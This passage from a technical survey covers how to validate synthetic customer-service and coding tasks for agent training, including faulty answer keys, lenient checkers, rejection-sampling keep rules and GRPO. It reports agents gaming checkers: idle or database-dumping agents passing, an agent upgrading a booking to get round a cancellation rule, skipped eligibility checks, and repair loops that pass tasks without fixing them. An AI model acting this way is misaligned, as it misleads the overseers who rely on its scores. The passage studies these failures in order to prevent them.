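Once the cause is clear, the developer can fix the instruction, the reference or the checker, or delete the task. Deleting is usually sensible for an isolated error in a large pool, since creating a new blueprint may take less work than diagnosing the fault. Repairing makes more sense when many tasks share the fault, as with an unclear policy clause or a broken tool, or when the task covers a rare type of request.

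A repaired blueprint is a new task, so the old successes and failures no longer apply. The replay, the policy tests and all the rollouts have to be run again. Conversations that passed under the old version need new scores before they enter the training data.

Automated repair loops are risky because they can make a task pass its test without fixing it. In ProgAgent, a loop may change the environment, tools, instruction or checker until the reference solution earns full reward. The loop would also end if the checker accepted a wrong solution. To reduce this risk, Li and colleagues use a separate agent to audit whether the tools, data and checker match the instruction, and repaired tasks go through the audit again.

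Rewriting a task until an agent passes is even more dangerous. The rewrite may make the task easier, such as by having Ana say how many bags the airline should charge for. It may also make the agent's error the expected answer. In the gold-member example, a rewriting loop could change the reference to charge for two bags, so the agent would pass every time and training would reinforce its mistake.

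Repeated attempts can also let a faulty task through by luck. Suppose a task's reference is wrong and an agent makes the same mistake in 10% of rollouts. A loop that runs eight rollouts per round, accepts the task after any success, and otherwise edits it and tries again has a 57% chance of accepting it in the first round and a 92% chance within three rounds, even if none of the edits fixes the error.

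A higher pass rate is the wrong goal for a repair. When Jin and colleagues corrected the errors in a sample of 100 database questions and retested 16 agents, the agents' scores changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms. Some agents had been getting credit for wrong answers. In their repair process, a reviewer agent reports a fault, an annotator decides whether to accept it, and an expert settles disagreements. The revised question then goes back to the reviewer agent.

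In WildAWM, if a task fails the counterfactual probe, the repair agent may edit only the checker and its scoring guide, not the task. Every gate that the edit might affect runs again, and the difficulty gate sends back tasks that have become too easy. As a further safeguard, a customer-service pipeline could keep the final databases from rollouts that clearly broke the policy. The checker should still reject those databases after any repair that leaves the customer's request unchanged.

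### Deciding what to do with one flagged task

The rows run roughly in order of cost, and the first one that fits decides what to do.

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The replay fails, or two replays differ | Broken reference, tool or checker | Repair the shared component, or delete the task |
| An empty rollout scores 1 | The checker tests nothing | Add the missing requirement, or delete the task |
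| Failures share one final database, and the policy permits it but not the reference | Wrong reference | Correct the reference and rerun everything |
| Failures share one final database, but the policy supports only the reference | Agents share a mistake | Keep the task as hard |
| Two or more final databases recur, and the policy permits them all | Ambiguity | Add the missing detail, or clarify the policy |
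| The database stays unchanged because the agent never gets a fact it needs | Omission in the instruction | Add the fact and rerun everything |
| Another agent succeeds without a hint, and its transcript follows the policy | Difficulty | Keep the task as hard |
| The agent succeeds only when it sees the full instruction | A problem in the conversation | Read the transcripts; fix the simulator if it withheld facts, or keep the task if the agent didn't ask |
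| The agent succeeds only with the reference actions as a hint | Omission or difficulty | Trace every argument to its source |
| Every rerun fails, and the final databases are scattered | Unknown | Leave the task out of training and retest it with the next stronger model |

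## Invalid tasks that pass the filter

The checks in the previous section start from a task that failed, so nobody diagnoses an invalid blueprint that has enough successes, and its conversations enter the training data as examples of good work. Version C of Ana's booking, which has the pricing error, shows how bad those examples can be.

### Reference actions that break the policy

The reference in version C charges for one bag instead of two, so only an agent that makes the same mistake can pass. If the agent makes that mistake in 10% of rollouts, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts passes is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, as in the faulty repair loop.

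The keep rule is the condition under which a task or conversation enters the training data. Prabhakar and colleagues kept successful conversations from up to three attempts, which would give this task a 27% chance of at least one success. A rule that keeps any success stores the conversations in which the agent undercharges Ana and discards those in which it charges the correct price.

Keeping only one successful conversation per task makes this worse. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks about bag fees, half are like version A, with a pass rate of 0.9, and half are like version C, with a pass rate of 0.1. With eight rollouts per task, keeping every success gives about 360 correct conversations and 40 that undercharge, so 10% are wrong. Keeping one success per task gives 50 correct conversations and about 28 that undercharge, so 36% are wrong.

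An agent can still learn to call the booking tool with well-formed arguments from an undercharged booking. But the example makes the agent worse at following rules, because it pairs a policy with a rewarded conversation that breaks it. The tools won't correct this habit later. In τ-bench's airline domain, Yao and colleagues deliberately let the agent fill in the number of paid bags, which they compare to the freedom real-world agents have.

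Real benchmarks contain tasks like version C. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks. In nine of these, the answer key contradicts the policy. Three of the nine depend on the certificate clause that Cao considers ambiguous. In five others the key includes a forbidden cancellation, and in the last it includes a forbidden change of destination. Kirgis and colleagues learned of Cuadron and colleagues' corrections only after finishing their review, so the two teams' agreement on 41 of the 50 tasks is good independent support for a fault rate of about half.

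*Soteria* (2026), a study of rule enforcement for agents, gives an example of an agent passing such a task. In task 7 of the τ²-bench airline set, whose reference actions Cao had already criticised, a GPT-5.4-mini agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it and another reservation. The checker gave full credit, although *Soteria* describes the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit.

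Developers can look for this defect directly by testing the reference actions against the policy. For coding agents, *Permission Denied* (2026) replays each task's reference solution under the strictest policy in the study. If the replay fails, the researchers try to write a solution that complies. They class a task as blocked by design if the policy forbids an action the task requires. Version C would belong to that class.

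Such a test depends on how its author reads the policy. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compiled the τ²-bench airline policy into executable rules and replayed the task set's 49 reference write calls through them. The rules blocked none, although Cao and *Soteria* both object to task 7. The studies may have used different versions of the tasks, but the rules also accept a similar workaround, upgrading from basic economy and then changing the flight. The study would also have counted a blocked reference call as an error in the rules, which assumes the answer key is right.

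Reading successful conversations takes longer but doesn't require a complete set of rules. Tasks that passed only once or twice are the best place to start. In the example, 93% of the version C tasks that pass at all do so only once or twice in eight rollouts. Only about 1 in 800 sound tasks with a pass rate of 0.8 would have one or two successes.

### Errors shared by the generator and the agent

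A stricter keep rule would stop version C in the example above. If a task needs at least six successes in eight, a 10% error rate gets it through only about 0.002% of the time. This protection disappears as the agent's mistake becomes more common:

| How often the agent makes the reference's mistake | At least 1 of 8 rollouts passes | At least 6 of 8 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 57% | 0.002% |
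| 50% | 99.6% | 14% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 96% |

The case in the last row is a risk when models from the same family write the blueprints and attempt them, as in APIGen-MT. If the generator misreads the policy as allowing two free bags, a closely related agent may make the same mistake. The agent then passes version C almost every time and fails version A, where the reference is right. As a result, the filter keeps invalid blueprints about this rule and removes the valid ones.

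Extra rollouts of the same agent don't help here, but an agent from another family might. If the second agent makes the mistake in only 10% of rollouts, there is a 96% chance that it will pass version C at most twice in eight attempts. A task that one agent nearly always passes and another nearly always fails deserves a review, even though the first agent's results look perfect.

It is unclear how often different model families share a misreading, but Kirgis and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the policy, the answer key and the transcripts of failed τ-bench runs, and asked whether each task was at fault. Of the 25 tasks that the manual review found sound, GPT-5 flagged 12 and Sonnet flagged nine. Both models flagged at least six of the same tasks, compared with about four expected by chance. This is weak evidence of shared error, especially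 since Cuadron and colleagues' review had also found fault with four of the nine tasks that Sonnet flagged. It is still a reason not to treat agreement between two families as proof that a blueprint is sound.

### Passing without doing the work

A checker may be too lenient even when the reference actions are correct. For example, τ-bench's checker doesn't penalize an agent for skipping a confirmation. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that only returns empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o solved about 35% of the airline tasks.

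The empty agent passes tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, because doing nothing leaves the database unchanged, as a correct refusal does.

Pass^k makes this agent look even better because it passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^k is 38% for any $k$. The 13 models that Kirgis and colleagues evaluated on the same 50 tasks had an average pass^5 of 20.8%. Capable agents can also score below 38% on a single attempt. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 solved 30% of the airline tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 16%, although Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54%.

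Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent can satisfy τ-bench's check for expected outputs by giving more information than the user asked for. An agent that dumps the whole database passes 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. In Ana's booking, an agent could say that the total might be $180, $230 or $280 and still pass the output check.

Nobody appears to have published the empty agent's score on the corrected versions of τ-bench. Correcting the answer keys could even raise that score. When a reviewer removes a forbidden cancellation from a task's reference actions and the task expects no other change, an agent that does nothing now passes.

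Two papers describe τ²-bench's scoring differently. *PolicyGuide* (2026) says a rollout succeeds only if the final database is correct and certain natural-language assertions hold. An empty conversation might fail those assertions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* says the official airline scoring checks the database and what the agent communicates. Under that scoring, an agent that never responds would still pass any refusal task with no expected outputs.

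Running a do-nothing agent on every blueprint takes very little compute. WildAWM rejects every task this agent passes, but that could remove all the refusal tasks and leave an agent with no practice in refusing requests. It is better to make the checker stricter. For a non-refundable ticket, it should require the agent to look up the reservation, leave it unchanged and tell the customer why. *Trajectory2Task* (Wang et al.) already covers the first two with its required and forbidden actions. A second baseline that lists every price in the database would similarly test the checks on expected outputs.

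### Checking how the agent reached the result

An agent can also make the right changes to the database but skip a step that the policy requires. Suppose the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says they booked this morning. If the agent cancels without checking the booking date and the customer is telling the truth, the rollout passes. An agent trained on that conversation learns to trust the customer's claim without checking it.

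Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, developed a test for this. Their method works in three steps:

1. Language models turn the policy into guard code, which checks whether a particular write call is allowed. Developers can inspect and correct this code before using it.
2. For each write call in a finished conversation, the program runs the guard and notes which records it has to read, such as the reservation's date.
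3. It then searches the earlier part of the conversation for a tool call that gave the agent the same information. If there isn't one, the agent acted without the facts it needed.

In one study, six models attempted each of Cuadron and colleagues' corrected airline tasks four times. Among conversations that changed the database and ended in the correct state, 8% to 17% skipped a required check, depending on the model. These tasks had already been carefully corrected, so fixing the blueprints doesn't remove the problem. The best version of the search for skipped checks matched human labels perfectly on about 400 conversations, but one of the study's researchers wrote all the labels.

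A process check can also be too strict. In one τ²-bench conversation with a score of 1, the system in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) deducted points because the agent didn't fetch the customer's details again after a cancellation. That step came from the system's predicted plan. A pipeline that rejects conversations for this could teach agents to make needless calls, so a process check should cite the policy sentence that requires the missing step.

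A language model that reads the transcript in place of a coded check misses serious violations. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labelled 120 τ²-bench conversations, and 11 contained a write that the policy forbade. The model judge passed 10 or 11 of these, even when it had the policy. A stronger judge passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. Asking the first judge again wouldn't have helped, because it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time.

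A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether a write occurred against whether the task expected one. It would miss version C, where the task expects a booking and the error is in the price. To catch that error, developers need policy tests that calculate the correct number of paid bags from the customer's records instead of taking it from the reference actions.

### Tool-Verifier's outcome and process checks

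*Training Verifier to Assessing Complex Real-World Tool-Use Trajectories* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines an outcome check and a process check to train Tool-Verifier-7B, a small model that accepts or rejects whole conversations. The outcome check compares final databases, as τ-bench does. For the process check, a committee of language models judges whether the customer stayed consistent, the agent behaved sensibly and each tool call suited the situation.

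A conversation became a positive training example if it passed both checks and a negative one if it failed both. This leaves out conversations that ended with the right database but followed a faulty process, where a process check is most useful. Tool-Verifier can still catch some of them. In one published case, an agent changed an order without first listing the changes and asking for confirmation. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the conversation, but Tool-Verifier rejected it for the missing confirmation.

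Annotators labeled 165 conversations to test the verifier and judged 60 of them good. Tool-Verifier's precision was 68.2%, so almost a third of the conversations it accepted were bad. GPT-4o's precision was 56.8%, and accepting every conversation would give 36.4%. However, GPT-4o accepted more of the good conversations, 81.9% compared with 71.6% for Tool-Verifier. With so few examples, the difference in precision could be due to chance.

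Sun, Chen and colleagues also report that precision falls to 36.3% without the outcome check and to 28.0% without the process check. The counts behind these figures add up to 42 and 49 good conversations instead of 60, so the percentages are a poor basis for deciding which check matters more.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on filtered and unfiltered synthetic conversations and tested it on τ-bench. In these results, each verifier judged a conversation five times and the majority decided:

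| Filter | Retail conversations kept | Retail score | Airline conversations kept | Airline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,658 | 16.6 | 5,759 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3,676 | 26.9 | 2,510 | 32.6 |
| Tool-Verifier | 3,295 | 34.2 | 2,063 | 39.3 |

The retail result is more convincing than the airline result. The retail score doubled with 29% less data and is far above the 6% that an idle agent gets. The airline score nearly tripled, but only to about the 38% that an idle agent gets. The model wasn't simply idle, because with single verdicts instead of majority votes, its airline score was 37.5% and its pass^5 was 20.0%, whereas an idle agent's two scores would be equal. Still, part of the gain could come from learning not to change the database. Reporting refusal tasks and action tasks separately would settle this.

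The unfiltered data also included conversations that ended with the database in the wrong state, so the comparison shows that filtering helps, but not how much a process check adds once a pipeline has removed the failed rollouts. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on every conversation that passes the outcome check, whether or not it passes the process check.

### Solutions the agent already knows

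An invalid task can also pass the filter if the model has seen the solution before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and prior exposure helped with some of them. In one, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` in Django, a web framework, but the task description doesn't ask for it. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and it passed the tests.

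OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 successes came from memory, and a capable model might sometimes guess a conventional name instead. To see how common such memorization was, it had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of the original fixes or task descriptions for some tasks. Gemini reproduced details of both word for word when given only a task's ID. Switching to another model family is therefore a weak safeguard when the solutions are public.

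New blueprints are safer in this respect, since no model can have seen them. But a pipeline can create the same problem over several rounds. Suppose developers fine-tune an agent on the first round's successes, including some undercharged bookings, and then use it to filter the same pool again. If the agent's rate of undercharging has risen from 10% to 50%, version C's chance of getting at least six successes in eight rollouts rises from 0.002% to 14%. The filtering agent should not have been trained on the pool.

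If that isn't possible, developers can change the details of a task and run it again. If they change the fare in the database and update the reference actions to match, an agent that remembers the old total will quote the wrong price. But this doesn't expose a misread rule, because an agent that has learned to charge for one bag will do so at any fare.

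## How the filter tilts fine-tuning data toward easy tasks

Even a filter that removed every invalid blueprint would distort the training data, because the valid tasks that pass it are easier on average than the valid tasks that went in. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example conversations. Developers usually choose these by rejection sampling, which means they collect several attempts at each task and keep only the successes.

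The method is still common. For *Marathoner* (2026), a teacher model attempted 53,000 computer tasks in each of three agent programs. The 40,820 successful rollouts, about 26% of the total, became the fine-tuning data.

### How each keep rule changes the mix

After $n$ rollouts, the chance of keeping a task with pass rate $p$ is $1-(1-p)^n$ if one success is enough and $p^n$ if every rollout must succeed. A pipeline that keeps every successful conversation keeps an average of $np$ conversations from that task.

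The 800 sound blueprints in the invented pool show the effect. Their three groups are easy tasks ($p = 0.8$), medium ones ($p = 0.3$) and hard ones ($p = 0.05$). With four rollouts per task, the expected results are:

| Keep rule | Kept | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800 tasks | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| One conversation from each task with any success | 676 conversations | 70.8% | 27.0% | 2.2% |
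| Every successful conversation | 1,840 conversations | 83.5% | 15.7% | 0.9% |
| Only tasks with 4 successes in 4 | 199 tasks | 99.0% | 1.0% | almost 0% |

More rollouts raise hard tasks' share of the data under only one of these rules. If the pipeline keeps one conversation from each task with at least one success, that share rises to 5.9% with 16 rollouts and 9.7% with 64, close to the original 10%. If it keeps every success, the share stays at 0.9% however many rollouts it runs, because an easy task always yields 16 times as many successes as a hard one. If it requires every rollout to succeed, each extra rollout tilts the data further toward easy tasks.

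This conflicts with the defence against faulty answer keys. Requiring six successes in eight rollouts kept out nearly all copies of version C, as long as the agent rarely made the same pricing error. But when the same rule is applied to the 800 sound tasks, 99.3% of the tasks it keeps are easy.

Real pools show the same pattern. In *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs*, an agent attempted 3,560 command-line tasks three times each. It solved 892 tasks all three times, 679 twice and 637 once. Keeping every successful rollout would have given 4,671 rollouts, with 57% coming from the quarter of tasks that the agent always solved.

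Prabhakar and colleagues used this kind of rule for APIGen-MT, keeping the unique successes from up to three attempts. With three full attempts, a task with $p = 0.8$ would contribute 2.4 conversations on average, and one with $p = 0.05$ would contribute 0.15. Removing duplicates hardly changes these averages because conversations are rarely identical.

The reported 67% success rate in simulation is a single average, so it doesn't determine how strong the tilt toward easy tasks is. If every task had a pass rate of 0.67, the filter would cause no tilt. If the agent always solved two thirds of the tasks and never solved the rest, the filter would remove every hard task.

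Prabhakar and colleagues' training method offsets some of the imbalance by treating each agent reply as a separate example, so long conversations count for more. The trained 70-billion-parameter model had a much higher success rate than GPT-4o on the longest third of τ-bench tasks, even though GPT-4o had played the agent in the training data. Enough long conversations evidently survived the filter to be useful. The researchers still list the discarded failures as a limitation, and suggest using them as contrasting examples in future.

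### Which customer-service tasks are at risk

The filter probably removes a larger share of tasks with several requests. Suppose an agent handles any one request correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It completes a four-request task only 41% of the time, so these tasks yield about half as many successful conversations as single-request tasks. A filter that requires success in all four attempts would keep 41% of the single-request tasks and 3% of the four-request ones. The same applies to tasks with a long chain of policy conditions, such as checking a customer's membership, then the bag allowance, then the balance on a gift card.

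The filter's effect is harder to predict for tasks where the agent should refuse a request. An agent that does nothing can pass some of these tasks, but a customer who keeps arguing gives the agent more chances to give in.

Data from Wang and colleagues' Trajectory2Task pipeline allows a partial test. The pipeline generates ordinary retail requests and three difficult kinds of task. In ambiguous tasks, the customer withholds an essential detail until the agent asks for it. In changing tasks, the customer switches goals or adds another request. In infeasible tasks, the request can't be fulfilled, and some customers try to talk the agent into breaking the rules.

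A strong model attempted each of 2,209 training tasks twice, and Wang and colleagues kept the 2,872 successful attempts. The first two columns of figures in the next table come from those counts. The last two come from a separate set of benchmark tasks, each of which the much smaller Qwen3-8B attempted three times.

| Kind of task | Share of training tasks | Share of kept conversations | Qwen3-8B: at least 1 of 3 | Qwen3-8B: 3 of 3 |
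|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.6% | 22.5% | – | 64.3% |
| Ambiguous | 36.0% | 34.4% | 72.3% | 38.5% |
| Changing | 25.3% | 24.6% | 64.9% | 52.3% |
| Infeasible | 17.2% | 18.6% | 42.2% | 24.8% |

With the strong model, filtering barely changed the mix, and the share of infeasible tasks rose slightly. The expected loss of refusals appears only with the weaker agent, Qwen3-8B. Filtering the benchmark tasks with Qwen3-8B and keeping those with three successes would have retained 64% of the ordinary tasks but only 25% of the infeasible ones. Changing to a stricter rule would have lowered retention most for ambiguous tasks, from 72% to 39%.

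These categories are broad, so the share of infeasible tasks could stay stable even if the filter removed the difficult ones. It may have kept tasks where the customer accepts the first refusal and dropped those where the customer argues.

Fine-tuning on the successes did help with the difficult kinds of task. Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 34% to 58% on infeasible tasks and from 56% to 70% on ambiguous ones, but only from 59% to 62% on changing ones. On infeasible tasks, the fine-tuned model took fewer forbidden actions but missed required ones more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have become too cautious.

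The evidence on long tasks comes from programming. *SWE-Master* (2026) made three to 12 attempts at each software problem. Success rates fell steadily as the number of turns grew, and most solved samples took 20 to 60 turns. Turn counts overstate the effect of task length, though, because an agent that is lost also takes more turns.

### Experiments on the harm

The clearest early measurements of this tilt come from mathematics. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular synthetic data set built by rejection sampling from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The hardest of MATH's five levels had the most problems in the original training set. The synthetic set had no new solutions for 51.1% of those hardest problems, and that level supplied only 10.5% of its examples.

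They then built three data sets of about 590,000 solutions each. One used the same number of attempts for every problem. Another continued sampling until each problem had 40 correct solutions. The last collected solutions in proportion to a problem's failure rate, with a target of 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for every problem. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning:

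| Model before fine-tuning | Equal attempts | Equal numbers of solutions | More solutions for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two models that were weaker at mathematics gained about four points, and the two stronger ones gained about one. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, in which case they needed new problems rather than more solutions to the old ones.

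On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems and the easiest benchmark, all four models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower when fine-tuned on the data that favoured hard problems than on the data that favoured easy ones. A developer whose customers mostly ask simple questions could therefore lose a little by shifting the data too far toward hard problems.

Another problem for agents is that more attempts may never produce the missing skill. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on GPT-4 demonstrations from WebShop, a simulated online shop. GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the training tasks. Several rounds of training and further attempts still left about half of the remaining tasks unsolved. The trained agent often picked an unsuitable product from the first page of results when it should have moved to the next page or searched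 again.

GPT-4 had tried those moves in many of its failed attempts, so Lan and colleagues looked for the useful parts. They restarted the trained agent from several points along each failed attempt. If the agent could finish the task from one of those points, GPT-4's earlier steps had probably helped, and the researchers added them to the training data. They also ran two large WebShop and ScienceWorld experiments, the latter in a text-based science environment, as well as one with a smaller sample of WebShop tasks. These are the success rates:

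| Training data | WebShop, 11,000 tasks | WebShop, 3,000 tasks | ScienceWorld, 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the expert's attempts, including failures | 37.2% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| The expert's successes only | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| Repeated rejection sampling | 52.0% | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| The same with six times as many attempts | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| Useful parts of failed attempts added | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |

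Making six times as many attempts added 1.0 to 2.6 points, which could be chance. Reusing parts of the failures added another 4.8 to 6.0 points with the same number of attempts per task. The first two rows show that a simpler fix, training on whole failures, did worse than discarding them in two of the three experiments and no better in the other.

Lv, E and colleagues (2026), in *FailForge*, tested a newer model on programming tasks and held the budget constant. Their teacher model attempted 2,401 tasks five times each and never solved 832 of them. They then gave each unsolved task five more attempts, in one of three ways, and added the first success to the training data:

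| Data added to the original successes | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 59.6% |
| Successes from five more ordinary attempts | 63.0% |
| Successes with a hint about the particular task | 63.8% |
| Successes with general advice on how to investigate | 66.2% |

A model wrote the advice after studying the failed attempts and the correct solution, and another model rejected any advice that gave the solution away. Lv and colleagues removed the advice from the conversations before training. The advice recovered just over a quarter of the unsolved tasks, which added a little over 200 training examples and raised the score by 6.6 points. Hints recovered more tasks but produced a weaker model, so the number of recovered tasks is a poor measure of the new data's value.

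Ordinary resampling gave about half of the improvement without any diagnosis, although Lv and colleagues present it as inadequate. The gap between 63.0% and 63.8% means very little, because it amounts to four tasks on a 500-task test in which many tasks are faulty.

The graph-based pipeline for command-line tasks offers weaker evidence in the same direction. Its developers generated three task sets from different starting material. The agent failed all three attempts at 16% of the tasks in the first set, 27% in the second and 38% in the third. Models trained on these sets scored 21.3%, 25.8% and 29.6%, respectively, on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The hardest set produced the best model, but it also had the greatest variety of tasks, so difficulty may not be the reason. The developers trained on failed attempts as well as successful ones, because failures can include useful diagnosis and recovery.

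For customer service, keeping whole failures seems unwise because Lan and colleagues' results are discouraging and a failed conversation may contain an unauthorised refund that the model would learn to imitate. As a compromise, *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes having a language model mark the steps of a failed attempt that are worth training on. Restarting from the middle of a failed conversation is also feasible, since the tools are deterministic and a program can replay the earlier calls. But the final check won't detect whether the earlier part skipped a required confirmation.

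### More attempts for harder tasks

The simplest remedy is to stop running a task once it has enough successes and use the saved rollouts on the others. *EvoCUA* (2026), a training pipeline for computer-use agents, does this with a series of increasing rollout budgets. Each budget has a minimum success rate, which falls as the budget grows, and a task moves to the next budget only if it misses that minimum.

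In the invented pool, stopping each task at its first success, with a limit of 64 attempts, brings the hard share to 9.7%. The 800 sound tasks need about 2,900 rollouts, fewer than the 3,200 needed for four attempts each, but the 200 invalid tasks use all 64 attempts and add 12,800. With a limit of 16, the whole pool needs about 5,500 rollouts, and the hard share is 5.9%. Invalid tasks use most of the rollouts, so it is better to diagnose a task after eight or 16 failures than to continue to 64.

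The last few hard problems can take far more attempts than all the others. Tong and colleagues estimate that about 5 million attempts would be enough to collect the full 40 solutions for at least 90% of the problems. For their own data sets, they pushed the share above 95%, which took about 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing on one A100 GPU. They acknowledge that stopping at 85% or 90% might have worked almost as well. A simulated customer-service conversation takes far more computing than a short mathematical solution, so a strict limit on attempts matters even more for these tasks.

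Making extra attempts at tasks with low pass rates also adds more conversations from invalid tasks that pass by mistake. In the invented set of 100 bag-fee tasks, half of which had version C's pricing error, the customer was undercharged in 10% of the conversations when every success was kept. Collecting the same number of successes for every task raises that share to 50%, and collecting them in proportion to each task's failure rate raises it to 90%. The mathematics experiments mostly avoided this problem because their problems came with reliable answers. A generated blueprint with a low pass rate should be inspected before more attempts are made.

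### Caps, quotas and stronger agents

A cap limits how many conversations any one task can contribute. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) reports an experiment with 30 attempts at each of 230 programming tasks. Keeping at most two successes per task gave slightly better results than keeping all of them and made training faster. A lower cap hurt performance because too little data remained.

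Capping the number of successes kept per task discards conversations the developer has already generated. In the invented pool with four rollouts per task, a cap of one discards 63% of the successes, and hard tasks still make up only 2.2% of what remains. A cap also can't restore tasks that have no successes.

A single success may also be too little to learn from. When Tong and colleagues made sure every hard problem had at least one solution but otherwise left the data skewed toward easy problems, scores on MATH barely improved. Setting the same minimum for easy problems raised accuracy on GSM8K by about eight points when the data set was small.

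The fine-tuning data also depends on how a pipeline chooses among successful attempts. The SWE-Gym team preferred those with the fewest turns. In customer service, that would favour conversations in which the agent skips confirmations or eligibility checks, so it is safer to choose at random among the conversations that pass a process check.

A developer might set the mix directly with quotas, requiring a certain number of conversations for each policy rule, for each number of requests, and for refusals to a customer who argues. If a group falls short after filtering, the generator writes more blueprints for it. Filling a quota of 100 hard tasks takes about 540 sound blueprints and 2,160 rollouts if each task has a pass rate of 0.05 and gets four attempts.

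In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea to build harder versions of the τ²-bench tasks. They controlled the number of tool calls in a task, sorted thousands of possible call sequences into groups and wrote one task per group. If a task repeatedly failed validation, they replaced it with another from the same group, so validation didn't remove whole types of work.

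Keren and colleagues also avoided discarding tasks just because an agent couldn't solve them unaided. They gave their validating agent the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some details missing, which it had to get from the customer. The finished tasks were much harder than the originals, with Gemini 3 Flash's success rates falling from 82–94% to 28–61%. These tasks were built for testing, but a training pipeline could use the same method.

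The most convenient remedy is a stronger agent. The one in the earlier example has pass rates of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.3 on the three groups. With four attempts per task, it raises the share of hard tasks in the filtered data from 2.2% to 7.8%, or from 0.9% to 3.7% if every success is kept. A stronger agent costs more per rollout but needs no change to the pipeline, and its effect is consistent with the small loss of difficult requests in Wang and colleagues' data.

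Adding a model's own successes to its training data can make it perform worse. In the SWE-Gym experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 15.3% of a test set after training on 491 successes from stronger models, but only 8.7% after training on those plus 868 successes of its own. The SWE-Gym team did not establish the cause. The added data may have tilted toward easier tasks, and training on it may also have reinforced the model's bad habits.

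### Reporting the mix before and after filtering

A developer can't judge any of these remedies without knowing what the filter removed. For each level of difficulty, the developer should record the number of tasks before and after filtering and the number of training conversations. Task counts alone would not show the 16-to-1 imbalance that comes from keeping every successful rollout.

Pass rates from the filtering rollouts are a poor basis for these levels. Of the sound tasks in the invented pool that the agent fails on all four attempts, about 65 are hard and 58 are medium. A separate set of rollouts on a random sample of tasks gives a fairer estimate but takes more compute.

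Features of the blueprint are easy to count and don't depend on the agent. The most useful are the number of write calls, the policy rules involved, and whether the correct outcome is a refusal. If 30% of the sound blueprints need three or more write calls but only 10% of the training conversations do, the developer knows that this group needs more attempts or more blueprints.

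## Choosing tasks for reinforcement learning

A task that the agent solves every time is a reliable source of examples for fine-tuning, but it is almost useless for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the training tasks, the checker's score serves as the reward, and each update makes the choices from higher-scoring rollouts more likely. If every rollout gets the same score, there are no better rollouts to reinforce. Developers therefore tend to keep tasks with middling pass rates, but ambiguous blueprints such as version B also have middling pass rates.

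### Groups without a signal

A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the agent attempts each task several times and the algorithm compares every rollout with the rest of its group. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, defines the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ as its reward minus the group's average:

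$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout's choices more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If six of eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.25 and each failure has an advantage of −0.75. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is 0. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, but the advantages are still 0 when all rewards in a group are equal.

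The model may still change slightly after a group whose rollouts all receive the same reward. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and this penalty doesn't depend on the rewards (*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, 2026). *ASTRA* (2026), a training framework for tool-using agents, leaves the penalty out, so such a group contributes nothing and the batch is effectively smaller than planned.

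In reinforcement learning, a blueprint that no rollout can pass only wastes conversations, but an invalid blueprint that some rollouts pass can teach the agent something wrong.

For a task with pass rate $p$, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, 34% of groups are mixed at $p = 0.05$, 94% at 0.3 and 83% at 0.8. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) proves that this share is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 99.2%. Mixed groups also carry more information when $p$ is near 0.5, because the average squared advantage is proportional to $p(1-p)$.

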